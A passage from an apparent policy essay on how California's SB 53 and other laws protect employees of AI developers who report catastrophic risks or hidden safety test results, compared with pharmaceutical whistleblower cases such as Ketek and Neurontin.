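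Employees often know about a problem before any official does, as the technician in the MER/29 case and the contractor's monitor in the Ketek trial did.

SB 53 bans developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law also bans developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A tester who knew about the missing run of 15 could therefore report it, though the developer might answer that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the company then fired the tester, and the tester could show that the report contributed to the firing, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous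 reports and give each person who uses it monthly updates.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw the results would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking. That law may not help if the danger is real but the company has broken no rule. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover an outside contractor like the Ketek monitor either, and it doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper or to METR.

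Illinois's law will also add whistleblower protections. The European code lists not retaliating against whistleblowers only as an example of a "healthy risk culture", but the EU's general whistleblower law also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward. The whistleblower in the Neurontin case sued on the government's behalf and received a share of the settlement. The prospect of that money made it easier to risk a career. In California, an AI developer's employee who reports a hidden test can recover legal fees after winning a retaliation suit, but may have given up a very well-paid job.
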